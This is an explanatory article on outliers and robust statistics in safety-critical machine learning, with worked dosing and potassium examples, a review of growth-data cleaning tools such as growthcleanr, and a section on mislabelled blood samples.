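# Outliers in safety-critical machine learning: faulty sensors, data-entry errors and deliberate manipulation

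## What an outlier is and how one record moves a model

In statistics and machine learning, an outlier is a record that lies far from the pattern of the rest of a data set. A record that fits the pattern of the majority is an inlier. A potassium level mistyped as 42 in a file where every other patient has about 4 is an outlier. So is the weight of one very heavy child among classmates of ordinary size, even though it may be correct. The term applies to any record that lies far from the rest, whatever the cause.

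A machine-learning program sets a model's parameters by fitting the model to past records. The model, which may be a line, a set of decision rules or a neural network, then predicts something about new cases, such as the dose a patient needs or the distance to the car ahead. Errors in the past records can therefore spoil predictions about people whose own data are correct. Engineers call a use safety-critical when a wrong output can injure or kill someone, as in medicine and autonomous driving.

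The contamination fraction, written ε, is the share of corrupted records in a data set. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) collected early estimates. A spot check in one clinic found gross errors in 8–12% of the medical data. Routine seismogram readings contained 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones. A set of about 3,000 industrial measurements with no visible errors was considered rare. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values was typical. These figures are half a century old, and the clinic's comes from a remark at a conference, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

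Astronomers introduced formal rules for rejecting suspicious readings in the 1850s and 1860s, but a theory of methods that tolerate bad readings took another century. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, studied how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when a small part of them comes from some other distribution. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with founding the field. Statisticians now call an estimator robust if its result changes little when a limited share of the records takes arbitrary values.

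### Bad records that look normal, and true ones that do not

Whether a measurement is wrong and whether it lies far from the others are separate questions. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a handbook for quality-control engineers, illustrate this with twenty invented measurements. Nineteen lie between 7.36 and 7.92, and one is 17.64. In their example, an investigation finds that someone had set the instrument wrongly for 17.64 and for three other measurements that lie among the good ones, so only one of the four errors is an outlier. Hampel described the same problem as "hidden contamination", which an analyst usually cannot detect.

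Correct data also contain extreme values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that in 100 correct readings from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the highest lies three or more standard deviations above the mean about one time in eight. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A rule that deletes everything beyond three standard deviations will therefore delete some true values from any large file, and in a medical file those values may belong to the sickest patients. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the example of cancer patients who survive for a very long time. These patients statistically resemble measurement errors, but they may be the most informative people in the study. The same review reports that some writers reserve "anomaly" for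 a record from a different process and "outlier" for a rare record from the usual one. The methods for finding them are essentially the same, so they do not distinguish between the two.

Ruff and colleagues also describe contextual anomalies, values that are ordinary in general but wrong in their setting. A mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in Antarctica but would be absurd in the Amazon. A weight of 16 kg is ordinary for a four-year-old but alarming for a twelve-year-old. A range check, which rejects values outside set limits, will miss the twelve-year-old's weight unless the limits depend on age.

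Bad records enter a data set in three main ways. A sensor can fail or drift, often producing a run of bad values. A person can mistype a number, confuse units or attach a result to the wrong patient; these errors affect scattered records and often have a recognisable form, such as a lost decimal point. Someone can also alter records on purpose, which security researchers call data poisoning when the aim is to change the model trained on them. *Robust Machine Learning*, Ye's lecture notes from the University of Queensland, lists sensor failures, data-entry mistakes, wrong units and malicious changes as reasons why real data are seldom clean.

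It also matters when the bad record arrives. Suppose a drug's correct dose is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a nurse enters a 16 kg child's weight as 160 kg. If a correct model is already in use, it returns 1,600 mg instead of 160 mg, a tenfold overdose for that child, but no one else's dose changes. If the record goes into the training data, the child may already have had the right dose, and the harm falls on later patients, whose doses come from a model that has learned the wrong relation. Ye makes a related distinction between outliers in training data, which an analyst would usually like to remove, and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed imperceptibly so that a finished model misclassifies them. An adversarial example looks like a regular case, and the model has to classify it correctly.

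### A misplaced decimal point

Ten patients have the following blood potassium levels, in millimoles per litre: 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. Their mean is 4.1, and so is their median, which for ten readings is the average of the middle two when sorted. If a clerk types one of the 4.2s as 42, the total rises by 37.8 and the mean rises by a tenth of that, to 7.88, which is nearly double the true mean and higher than any real reading. The median stays at 4.1 because the false reading moves to the end of the order and the middle two readings don't change.

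A rule that flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean cannot catch this error. The error raises the standard deviation from 0.18 to 11.99, so the false reading lies only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. Typing 420 or 4,200 would not have raised that score. If nine readings equal x and the tenth equals x + 10y, the mean is x + y and the standard deviation is y√10. The tenth reading's score is then 9y/(y√10), which simplifies to 9/√10, or 2.85, however large the error is. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report Shiffler's general result that no score among n readings can exceed (n − 1)/√n. A three-standard-deviation rule therefore needs at least eleven readings to flag anything.

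Statisticians call this masking: bad records distort the mean, spread or fitted line that an analyst uses to look for them, so they go unflagged. Several errors together mask each other more strongly. If the clerk had typed both 4.2s as 42, each would have scored only 1.9. Swamping is the reverse, in which good records get flagged because bad ones have distorted these measures.

To keep the bad reading from inflating the measure of spread, Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median of the readings' distances from their own median. For the potassium list with its error, the distances in order are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 37.9, so the MAD is 0.15. Their modified score is 0.6745 times a reading's distance from the median, divided by the MAD. The constant puts the score on the same scale as ordinary standard deviations when the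 data are normally distributed. They suggest flagging scores above 3.5. The false 42 scores about 170, and no correct reading scores above 1.4.

The MAD can also fail. In the course slides *Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw (2019) warns of "implosion", in which an estimate of spread shrinks towards zero and the scores that divide by it become meaningless. If more than half of the potassium readings had been exactly 4.1, which coarse rounding can cause, the MAD would have been zero and any other value would have had an infinite score.

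A range check would also have caught the 42, since no living patient has such a potassium level. If the clerk had instead swapped the digits and typed 2.4, the value would have been possible, though dangerously low. Its modified score in this list would be about 7.4, well above the cutoff, but a patient whose potassium really was 2.4 would get the same score, so the score can't distinguish a typing error from a true reading. Rousseeuw's slides contain a similarly ambiguous example of ten incomes, one of them enormous (on a logarithmic scale it scores 2.8 by the classical rule and 31 by a robust one). That income might come from a different distribution than the rest, or all ten might come from a single distribution with a long tail, and a sample of ten is far too small to tell.

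Hampel's survey contains a medical case of this kind. In 1905 Cushny and Peebles published data on how much two sleeping drugs prolonged their patients' sleep, and textbooks copied the figures for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten differences between the drugs lie between zero and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, while the series of robust estimates Hampel tried all fell between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 0.70 to 2.46, nearly twice as wide as the interval from one of the robust methods. Hampel wrote that robust estimators help "to control and expose contamination, not to interpret it", and these calculations cannot establish whether the 4.6 came from a mistake or from a patient on whom the two drugs acted very differently.

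### A child of 160 kg

The problem is worse with a fitted line, because a bad record can pull the line so far towards itself that the record appears to fit well. For example, five children weigh 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 kg and receive doses of 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 mg, always 10 mg per kilogram. A sixth child weighs 16 kg and receives 160 mg, but the nurse enters the weight as 160 kg.

An analyst who wants to recover the dosing rule fits a straight line by least squares. This method minimizes the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between a recorded dose and the dose the line predicts. The five good records give a slope of exactly 10 mg per kilogram. Adding the sixth record reduces the slope to about 0.16, and the line is nearly flat at 140 mg.

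| Recorded weight (kg) | Recorded dose (mg) | Dose on the fitted line (mg) | Residual (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 139 | −39 |
| 12 | 120 | 139 | −19 |
| 14 | 140 | 139 | +1 |
| 16 | 160 | 140 | +20 |
| 18 | 180 | 140 | +40 |
| 160 (true weight 16) | 160 | 163 | −3 |

A model fitted to these six records would recommend a dose 39% too high for a 10 kg child and 22% too low for an 18 kg child. The false record has a residual of about 3 mg, so it looks normal (masking), while two of the correct ones are off by about 40 mg and look like outliers (swamping). An analyst who deletes the record with the largest residual and fits again will delete the 18 kg child's record first and the 16 kg child's next.

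The false record stands out by its leverage, which measures how strongly a record's input values let it pull the fitted line towards itself. For a line with one input, leverage equals 1/n, where n is the number of records, plus the record's share of the total squared distance of all inputs from their mean. Here that is 1/6 + 14,803/17,803, or 0.998, and the highest possible value is 1. With the weight entered correctly, the same record would have had a leverage of 0.23. A leverage of 0.998 means that if the recorded dose went up by 1 mg, the line at that point would go up by 0.998 mg. The line therefore passes very close to the record whatever dose is recorded, which is why the residual is so small.

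Carnegie Mellon University's regression lecture *Outliers and Influential Points* explains that a record can strongly influence a fit without having a large residual, and can have a large residual without much influence. The lecture uses "outlier" only for records with large residuals, which is narrower than the sense used here. By that definition, the 160 kg child would not be an outlier.

A record with high leverage may still be correct. Hampel imagined a series of astronomical observations that included a single one from antiquity. It lies far from the others in time, and it may be physically impossible or the most valuable observation in the series. Leverage can also miss a group of bad records. To test a single suspect record, one can fit the line without it and measure how far it then lies from the line. For the 160 kg child the distance is 1,440 mg, which confirms that the record is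 wrong. If the file held two copies of the false record, removing either would leave the other in place, so the line would stay flat and the residual would still be about 3 mg. *Robust Regression Examples*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, cites a warning by Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren that leverage and the classical distance measure behind it are not entirely safe when there are several outliers.

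### Limiting the pull of a single record

Both examples go wrong because they minimize squared error. The mean is a least-squares estimate, since it is the number with the smallest sum of squared distances to the readings. Under squared error, a record's pull on the fit is proportional to its residual, so a record ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard, without limit. In the dosing example, the correct line misses the false record by 1,440 mg, which is about 2.07 million when squared. The flat line misses almost every child, but its squared residuals add up to only about 3,900, so it is the better fit under least squares by a factor of more than 500.

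*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) introduced a way to study this pull by plotting the effect of one additional record on an estimate against the record's value. For the mean, the plot is a straight line, so the effect has no limit. Robust estimators limit the effect in several ways.

The median limits the effect of an extreme reading by using only the order of the readings. A reading above the middle counts the same whether it is 4.4 or 42. Trimming drops a fixed share of the readings from each end before averaging. Dropping one from each end of the potassium list removes 3.8 and 42 and leaves a mean of 4.13. Huber's loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. For a residual r and a chosen limit δ, the penalty is r²/2 when |r| ≤ δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise. The method behaves like the mean near the centre, but past the limit the penalty grows linearly,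 so a record's pull on the estimate stays at δ however far away it lies. With δ set to 1.5 robust standard deviations, the potassium estimate is 4.13, and it would still be 4.13 if the typing error were 420 instead of 42.

A method's breakdown point is the standard measure of how much corruption it can tolerate. It is the smallest fraction of bad records that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of n records it is 1/n, since one bad record is enough. For the median it is about one half, so four of the ten potassium readings could take any value and the median would still lie within the range of the correct ones. No sensible estimator can do better than one half, because past that point most of the records are bad and there is no way to tell from the data which ones are good. A trimmed mean breaks down once the bad records at one end outnumber those dropped there,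 so the version above fails with two errors of 42 and gives 8.85.

Robust methods lose some precision when the data contain no errors. Rousseeuw's slides give the median's efficiency as 64% for clean normal data, meaning that it needs roughly 100 readings to match the precision of the mean with 64. Huber's method with a limit of 1.345 standard deviations keeps 95% efficiency. This small loss of precision protects against unlimited error, which explains why Huber's loss became so common.

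Huber's loss protects fitted lines much less than it protects estimates from single readings. It limits the pull of a large residual, but the 160 kg child can have a small residual if the line passes near it. With δ set at 10 mg, the total penalty is 14,350 for the correct line and about 985 for the flat one, so minimizing the loss still favours the flat line. Absolute error gives the same result, with totals of 1,440 and 121. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, states the general result that both methods have a breakdown point of zero for regression in large samples, the same as least squares, because a single record with an extreme input can carry the line away. Later methods that also gave less weight to records with extreme inputs could withstand at most a fraction 1/(p + 1) of bad records, where p is the number of inputs, counting the constant term as one. With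 19 inputs and a constant, that is under 5%, at the bottom of Hampel's range for ordinary data.

Ye's notes describe a test on 506 records of house prices around Boston. When Ye put some of the prices, the quantity to be predicted, into the wrong unit, absolute error and Huber's loss performed better than least squares. None of the four robust methods in the test worked well when the wrong unit was instead in an input, the concentration of nitric oxides in the air.

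Rousseeuw proposed minimizing the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. For the correct dosing line, five of the six squared residuals are zero and one is very large, so the median is zero. No other line achieves that, so the method returns a slope of 10. The false record is then easy to spot because it lies 1,440 mg from the line. With one input, the method amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the records.

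He tested the idea on 30 simulated points scattered around a line with slope 1, plus a cluster of 20 bad points off to one side. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and Huber's method and two of its refinements gave practically the same line. The least median of squares gave 0.97. The largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points, just as in the dosing table. *A Multiple Regression Technique for Detecting Outliers* (Leroy and Rousseeuw, 1985) concluded that least squares is unreliable unless the analyst first looks for outliers, and offered a program for doing so. Their book, *Robust regression and outlier detection* (Rousseeuw and Leroy, 1987), presents such high-breakdown methods to practitioners. Rousseeuw's proposed routine is still reasonable. The analyst fits the line both ways, trusts least squares if the two agree, and otherwise inspects the records far from the robust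 line.

The 1984 method is statistically very inefficient on clean data, so its estimates are less precise, and its search through candidate lines was slow even for a handful of inputs. Another approach is trimming, which drops the records with the largest residuals during fitting and repeats until the selection stops changing, as the TRIM algorithm does with poisoned data.

### Random errors and chosen ones

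Huber's theory assumes that each record comes from the distribution of good records, G, with probability 1 − ε and from another distribution, H, with probability ε. The data then follow F = (1 − ε)G + εH, where H can be any distribution. Huber looked for the estimator that performs best under the worst possible H. When G is normal and H is symmetric, the hardest mixture to estimate is normal in the middle with heavier tails, and the best estimator for it minimizes Huber's loss. The shape of the loss therefore follows from this worst-case problem, and its limit depends on ε.

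In this picture, errors can be arbitrarily bad but fall on records at random, so the remaining good records are still a fair sample of good records. This describes typing errors reasonably well. It fits a faulty sensor less well, since faults may come in runs or only in certain conditions, and it does not fit an adversary who reads the file first, then chooses which records to change and picks the new values with the model in mind. Loh's lecture course *Robust statistics* (2023) lists adversarial contamination among the modern perspectives on the subject, after the classical ones of Huber and Hampel.

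Suppose that an attacker who has seen the dosing data may change one dose among the five correct records and wants the change to pass a range check. Raising the 10 kg child's dose from 100 to 180 mg cuts the least-squares slope from 10 to 2, and the new dose passes the check because 180 mg already occurs elsewhere in the file. The altered record has a residual of 32 mg, and the 12 kg child's correct record has one just as large in the opposite direction. If the same 80 mg had been added by chance to the dose of the 14 kg child, in the middle of the weights, the slope would have stayed at 10 and the line would have moved up by 16 mg. A random error lands on one of the two end records two times in five, whereas an attacker who has seen the file picks one every time.

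The breakdown point applies unchanged to this situation. Rousseeuw's definition, taken from Donoho and Huber, lets any m of the n records take any values and involves no probabilities, so it already assumes the worst choice. The least-median line through the five altered records still has a slope of 10 and leaves the false dose 80 mg away. But the breakdown point only rules out unlimited damage. For normal data, Rousseeuw's slides give the largest shift in the median that a fraction ε of bad records can cause under Huber's model. It works out to 0.14 standard deviations for ε = 10%, 0.43 for 25% and 0.97 for 40%. An attacker can cause the full shift in the most harmful direction, using values that no range check would reject. In the original potassium list, changing both 3.8 and 3.9 to 4.4 moves the median from 4.1 to 4.2 and leaves ten readings that all look healthy.

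## Typing errors in height and weight records

Most false records in medical files are accidents, and height and weight records are useful for studying them. Staff type in these numbers at almost every visit, often under time pressure, and a child's drug doses depend on weight. Many children are also measured repeatedly, so an analyst can compare a suspect value with the same child's earlier and later values as well as with other people's.

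### What the errors look like

Garies, McBrien and colleagues (2021), in *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance using primary care electronic*, examined the records of 48,377 adults with high blood pressure at 53 clinics in Alberta, Canada. The recorded weights of the 24,889 women ranged from 1.8 to 477 kg, with a mean of 90.4 kg and a median of 80 kg. Mistakes explain only part of the gap between the mean and the median, because body weights are skewed even without errors.

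When the researchers plotted weight against height, the errors formed clusters. Some patients apparently weighed about 10 kg, probably because someone had typed 10 instead of 100. A few weights looked like heights in metres. Others lay between 150 and 200 and were probably heights in centimetres, so a person of 100 kg and 175 cm would be recorded as 175 kg and 100 cm. Comparing each patient's successive weights showed two more clusters, of people who had apparently gained or lost about 100 kg in a short time, probably because staff had recorded one weight in kilograms and the next in pounds. The network that supplied the data had already removed values outside certain limits, so the clinics' own files may contain more extreme errors.

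Carried-forward values are harder to detect. They occur when someone enters a child's old height or weight under the date of a new visit instead of measuring the child again. The old value was once correct and is an inlier, so it passes any range check, but it makes the child appear to have stopped growing.

### How common they are

Published error rates for height and weight records range from 0.03% to 4.5%, according to *Is it time to stop sweeping data cleaning under the carpet?* (Woolley, Handel and colleagues, 2020). Much of that spread comes from differences in data-cleaning methods. The paper cites a review of 42 growth studies in which 41% did not describe any data cleaning and another 26% described it too vaguely to repeat. When the reviewers ran the remaining methods on a single data set, the share of values flagged ranged from 0.04% to 1.68%.

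The definition of an error matters as much. *Automated data cleaning of paediatric anthropometric data from longitudinal electronic health records* (Phan, Borca and colleagues, 2020) examined children's growth records at University Hospital Southampton in England. An endocrinologist reviewed the records and judged 208 of 89,258 weights (0.23%) and 302 of 55,688 heights (0.54%) implausible. The researchers then also counted as errors every height that had fallen by at least 1 cm since an earlier visit, and every height after age 18 that differed by more than 1 cm from the patient's median. That raised the error rate for heights to 3.1%. Most of the additions were small decreases, which can happen when a child wears shoes at one visit but not the next. These are measurement errors rather than typing errors, and they would do much less damage to a model than a misplaced decimal point.

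Rates of flagged values are even higher. In *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data with an application*, Burrows, Heiskala and colleagues (2024) looked for genes that affect body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) in 71,336 children from six cohorts. They excluded between 4.2% and 16% of each cohort's measurements, mostly because a height or weight was missing or duplicated. In *Cleaning of anthropometric data from PCORnet electronic health records using automated algorithms*, Lin, Rifas-Shiman and colleagues (2022) flagged 17.5% of 24.2 million measurements of American children. Carried-forward values accounted for 8.0 percentage points of this, and extra measurements from the same day for another 7.6. Their program identified only 587 measurements as height and weight swaps.

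Nobody can prove years later that a flagged value is an error, because proof would require having weighed the child again on the same day. Garies and colleagues point out that even the full patient chart may not help, because its structured fields probably contain the same mistakes. Every accuracy figure for these methods therefore depends either on a doctor's opinion about which values are wrong or on errors that researchers planted.

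### Comparing a child with itself

Burrows and Lin both used growthcleanr, a free package for the statistics language R. *Automated identification of implausible values in growth data from pediatric electronic health records* (Daymont, Ross and colleagues, 2017) describes the original method. The steps below follow the version 2 code in *R/pediatric_clean.R*.

The program first converts each measurement to a standard deviation score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the typical value for children of that age and sex. A healthy child's score changes slowly even while the child grows quickly. The program then works through the errors roughly in order of how recognisable they are:

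1. It looks for swaps by exchanging the height and weight from a single day and recalculating both scores. If the original weight was more than 4 standard deviations too high, the height more than 7 too low, and both exchanged values fit the child's other measurements closely, it swaps them back.
2. It can look for unit errors in the same way, by multiplying or dividing weights by 2.2 and heights by 2.54. A converted value replaces the original only if it lies within 0.3 standard deviations of what the child's other measurements suggest. growthcleanr leaves this step off by default in version 2.
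3. It excludes any value identical to the child's previous one as carried forward.
4. It excludes values more than 25 standard deviations from the reference, a limit so wide that only absurd numbers exceed it.
5. It compares each remaining value with a weighted moving average of the child's other values.

The moving average gives more weight to measurements taken close in time. R-universe, a repository of R packages, lists the default exponent as −1.5, so a measurement four times as far away in time counts about an eighth as much. Timing matters because a change that would be normal over a year can be suspicious over a week. *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations in electronic health record*, which applies a similar average to the records of American veterans, gives the example of a man who weighs 200 pounds five times in three months and 180 pounds once. The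 180 is probably wrong, but there would be no reason to doubt either weight if he had weighed 200 pounds one year and 180 the next.

For a child with at least three measurements, growthcleanr flags a value if its score is above 3.5 or below -3.5, differs from the moving average by more than 3.5 in the same direction, and differs from two variants of that average by more than 3. Suppose a girl's weight scores at five visits, six months apart, are 0.1, 0.2, 3.9, 0.1 and 0.0. The moving average for the third visit, calculated from the other four scores, is about 0.1. The 3.9 is 3.8 above it, so the program flags it. But the 3.9 also distorts the averages for the neighbouring visits. It raises the average for the second visit to 1.6, which puts the valid score of 0.2 1.4 below average. To avoid flagging good values because of a bad one, a problem called swamping, the program removes only the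 worst value, recalculates all the averages and repeats until it finds nothing more to remove. With the 3.9 removed, the second visit's score is only 0.1 from its average.

Later steps use narrower limits, check whether a child's height has increased too fast or decreased, and exclude the child's whole series if too much of it looks wrong.

A boy whose weight score is 5.5 at every visit passes the moving-average test, because his own average is also 5.5. This is the test's main advantage over a range check, which would delete all his weights if its upper limit were 5. The advantage depends on having enough measurements, most of them correct. Lin and colleagues show an example of a child with many impossible values and few plausible ones, where growthcleanr flagged a plausible one. No method that relies only on the child's own series could be expected to do better, for the same reason that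 the median fails when more than half of the readings are false.

The manual for version 3.0.0, *growthcleanr* (Daymont, Grundmeier and colleagues, 2026), describes the package as a modified version of the 2017 algorithm. It has tighter outer limits, and by default it keeps some repeated values if the child's score has hardly moved since the original measurement, which makes sense for teenagers who have stopped growing. It adds a column that labels each row "Include" or gives the reason for recommending exclusion, without deleting or editing any data. An earlier growthcleanr guide likewise lets the researcher decide whether to accept an exclusion or investigate it.

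### How well it works

Daymont and colleagues developed the method on 2,000,595 measurements of 280,610 patients from 46 primary care sites. It excluded 3.8% of the weights and 4.5% of the heights, with large differences between sites. In a test on 400 measurements that physicians also judged, it flagged 97% of the values the physicians considered implausible (its sensitivity) and kept 90% of those they considered plausible (its specificity). In a separate test with simulated errors, it found 95% of the false weights and 98% of the false heights.

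The specificity of 90% can't apply to the whole file, because the program would then have flagged a tenth of all correct values, and it excluded less than 5% of all measurements. The stratified sample of 400 must have contained a larger share of hard cases than the full data. A specificity of 90% across the whole file would be poor, since errors are so rare that most of the flagged values would be correct.

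The 97% may not carry over to other data either. Woolley and colleagues cite a comparison of three methods that all had specificities above 98% but sensitivities below 19%, and growthcleanr did worst. Lin and colleagues cite a comparison in which growthcleanr beat both a range-based and a regression-based method. Results this different suggest that sensitivity depends mostly on which errors a test contains, since a weight that is ten times too high is easy to find but an error of 2 kg is nearly impossible to tell from a real change.

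### A range check and a fitted line

The usual alternative is a fixed range check on the standard deviation scores. The World Health Organization's limits exclude heights more than 6 standard deviations from the reference, and weights more than 6 below it or 5 above. *New growth charts for children and adolescents in Catalonia, Spain* used these limits to clean records from 2013 to 2019. In Southampton records, the same limits removed 1,386 of 214,983 weights and 814 of 146,635 heights, less than 1% of each. The standard deviation of the height scores, which should be close to 1, still fell from 5.90 to 1.32, because a few implausible values had caused nearly all of the excess.

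The range check misses any error that would be a possible value for another child of the same age. It can also remove correct values. Phan and colleagues warn against applying the limits blindly to patients with growth disorders or severe obesity. The department with the highest share of weights outside the limits (1.2%) was paediatric endocrinology, which treats such patients, so some of those weights may well have been correct.

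Phan and colleagues therefore added a second stage. For a child with at least four measurements, their protocol fits a straight line to the scores by age. It sets aside records that move the line too much, fits the line again, and flags heights more than 2 standard deviations from the new line and weights more than 2.9. They call this robust regression, but the protocol starts from an ordinary least-squares line and finds influential records by leaving out one at a time. That test can miss two similar errors because each still pulls the line when the other is left out, as two copies of the 160 kg child would.

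Judged against the endocrinologist's labels, the protocol found 189 of the 208 false weights (91%), but it also flagged 2,110 weights that he considered plausible. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was only 8.2%, so a reviewer would have to check about twelve flagged weights to find one error. The protocol left 97.6% of the plausible weights alone, but only one weight in 430 was wrong, so the false alarms still outnumbered the true ones.

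The reported figures for heights are better, with a sensitivity of 97.9% and a positive predictive value of 37.9%. But 1,428 of the 1,730 "true" errors were heights that had failed the protocol's own two extra rules, so the protocol was almost certain to flag them. It missed 36 of the 302 errors that the endocrinologist had picked out himself, a sensitivity of 88%. Without the rule-based errors, the positive predictive value is about 9%, nearly the same as for weights. Phan and colleagues also chose their cutoffs on these same records, which tends to inflate the results.

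Lin and colleagues ran growthcleanr and the Southampton protocol on the same American data. Growthcleanr flagged 19.5% of the heights and the protocol 22.1%, but often not the same ones, and the protocol flagged only about 15% of the values that growthcleanr labelled as carried forward. After cleaning, 9.0% of the children's body mass indices counted as severe obesity with growthcleanr and 8.0% with the protocol. The protocol may have deleted correct measurements of some severely obese children, growthcleanr may have kept some errors, or both. Without a true measurement for each child, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the difference.

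### Three patients whom the cleaning removed

A study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows how this can go wrong for patients with rare conditions. In *An EHR-based framework for modeling growth curves and constructing growth centile charts*, Shyr, Tinker and colleagues (2026) wanted to draw growth charts for children with genetic disorders. Doctors compare a child's height with a chart to check whether the child is growing normally. A chart of the general population is a poor guide for children with disorders such as Down syndrome, and many genetic disorders have no chart of their own.

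The study used 2,253,058 height measurements from 452,470 patients aged 2 to 20. Only 2,957 of the patients had one of the 15 disorders studied, including 99 with Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue disorder that makes people unusually tall, and 67 with Prader-Willi syndrome, which usually makes them short.

The cleaning had two stages. Growthcleanr first removed extreme values, carried-forward values and duplicates. The researchers then fitted a growth model called SITAR, which assumes that all children follow one underlying curve. The model adjusts the curve for each child by shifting it up or down, moving it earlier or later, and stretching or compressing it in time. The researchers excluded any measurement whose residual was more than 4 standard deviations from zero.

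Some genetic disorders cause extreme but genuine growth, so the researchers then reviewed the excluded measurements by hand. They restored three patients whose data had been removed because of extreme heights, two with Marfan syndrome and one with Prader-Willi syndrome.

They do not report which of the two stages was responsible. SITAR and growthcleanr both compare a child mainly with his or her own growth, so neither should flag a child just for being tall. SITAR could still be unreliable for a child whose growth curve has an unusual shape, and Shyr and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not suit highly irregular growth. Growthcleanr could be unreliable for a child who has few measurements.

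Three patients out of 452,470 would make no difference to a chart of the general population, but they matter much more to the Marfan charts because the study had only 44 boys and 55 girls with the syndrome. In groups that small, the 95th centile line, the height that only 5% exceed, depends largely on the two or three tallest children of each sex. Without the tallest patients, that line would probably have been too low, and a doctor using the chart might have considered a typical tall Marfan patient abnormal even for the syndrome. The paper gives no charts without the three patients, so the size of the effect is unknown. With the patients restored, boys with Marfan syndrome were on average 13.1 cm taller than unaffected boys, and girls 13.2 cm taller than unaffected girls.

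The review worked because the researchers knew the diagnoses and had reason to expect extreme heights. Otherwise, they might have deleted records of the patients the charts were meant to serve. An ordinary clinic's file may include children with undiagnosed Marfan syndrome. Their unusual height could help a doctor make the diagnosis, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the syndrome could easily mistake it for a typing error.

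### What wrong weights do to models and doses

Most of the evidence on how uncleaned records cause harm concerns summary statistics. Woolley and colleagues took 236,564 human weights that others had already cleaned, then added duplicates and introduced errors into 1% of the values. The mean rose from 41 to 64 kg and the standard deviation from 30 to 1,136 kg. Most of the rise in the mean came from the weights they had multiplied by 1,000, about one record in 2,200, so even a very loose range check would have prevented it. In the real data used by Lin and colleagues, the highest weight recorded for a child was 580 tonnes before cleaning. Growthcleanr reduced the standard deviation of the weights from 155 to 28 kg, but the mean rose only from 46.8 to 47.4 kg.

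We cannot tell from these results how much worse a model's predictions would be. Harrall, Bird and colleagues (2024) argue that removing implausible values reduces noise and makes it easier to relate children's growth to later disease. This is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of the benefit. Woolley and colleagues also note that errors in an input variable pull a fitted slope towards zero, an effect called regression dilution.

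An error need not be absurd to distort a model, as the dosing example from the previous section shows. Suppose the nurse had entered the sixth child's weight in pounds, so that 16 kg became 35.3. That weight is ordinary for an older child but far enough from the other five to have high leverage (0.92). The least-squares slope falls from 10 mg per kilogram to 1.8, and the model recommends 130 mg for a 10 kg child who should get 100. A single error of this kind would hardly matter among thousands of correct records, but a clinic that routinely mixed up its units could still shift the line.

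Errors in recorded weight have led to wrong doses for real patients when the dose was calculated directly from the weight. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data Based on the International* (Aerts, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study by Hirata and colleagues of 79,000 emergency visits by children under five. In that study, 0.63% of the weights were wrong, and 34% of those errors led to a wrong dose. This is about 170 dosing errors, or one in every 470 visits. The paper also describes an earlier study by Selbst and colleagues of medication errors in a children's emergency department. Of the patients whose medication errors came from a wrong weight, 30% needed extra monitoring, 6% a further examination and 12% treatment.

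Cleaning software like growthcleanr would not have prevented those doses. Lin and colleagues note that it works only on data already recorded and cannot check a weight as someone types it in. The next dose depends on the newest weight, which has no later measurements to compare it with. Version 2 also deliberately does not correct swaps or unit errors in a child's first or last measurement.

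## Blood samples labelled with the wrong patient

A laboratory can measure a blood sample correctly and still report a false result if the tube carries another patient's name. Hospitals call this error "wrong blood in tube". It happens when a nurse draws the intended patient's blood but attaches someone else's label, or draws the wrong patient's blood and labels it with the intended patient's details. Each value is a correct measurement of a real person's blood, so it is usually an inlier and passes a range check.

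*Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar and Kaufman, 2022) collected reports of 331 such errors from 36 centres in 11 countries. The two kinds of error were almost equally common. The reports described the circumstances of 260 errors. In 61% of these, another patient's labels or tubes were within reach when staff drew the blood, and in 53% staff had not confirmed the patient's identity. Poor training contributed to only 3%.

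Mislabelling is most dangerous in transfusion, because the laboratory uses the sample to determine which red cells a patient can safely receive. *Emergency departments are higher-risk locations for wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of 80 deaths from incompatible blood groups reported to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2019. Mislabelled samples caused 21 of these deaths, 17 in the first decade and four in the second. Staff did not have to check the blood group against an earlier result or a second sample in any of the 21 cases.

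Staff catch far more of these errors in time. *Near Miss (NM) Reporting* (2026), from SHOT, the British scheme for reporting transfusion hazards, counts 992 in 2025, up from 899 in 2024. Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, who analysed the reports for the scheme, knew both blood groups in 719 cases. In 336 of those (47%), the patient could have received incompatible red cells.

They also describe a case in which a request form carried the wrong bed number, so staff took blood from the wrong patient. The blood count showed a shortage of all types of blood cell, which did not fit the intended patient's earlier results. A repeat sample confirmed the mistake. The laboratory would probably have issued the report if the other patient's blood had been healthy or if it had held no earlier results.

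### How often it happens

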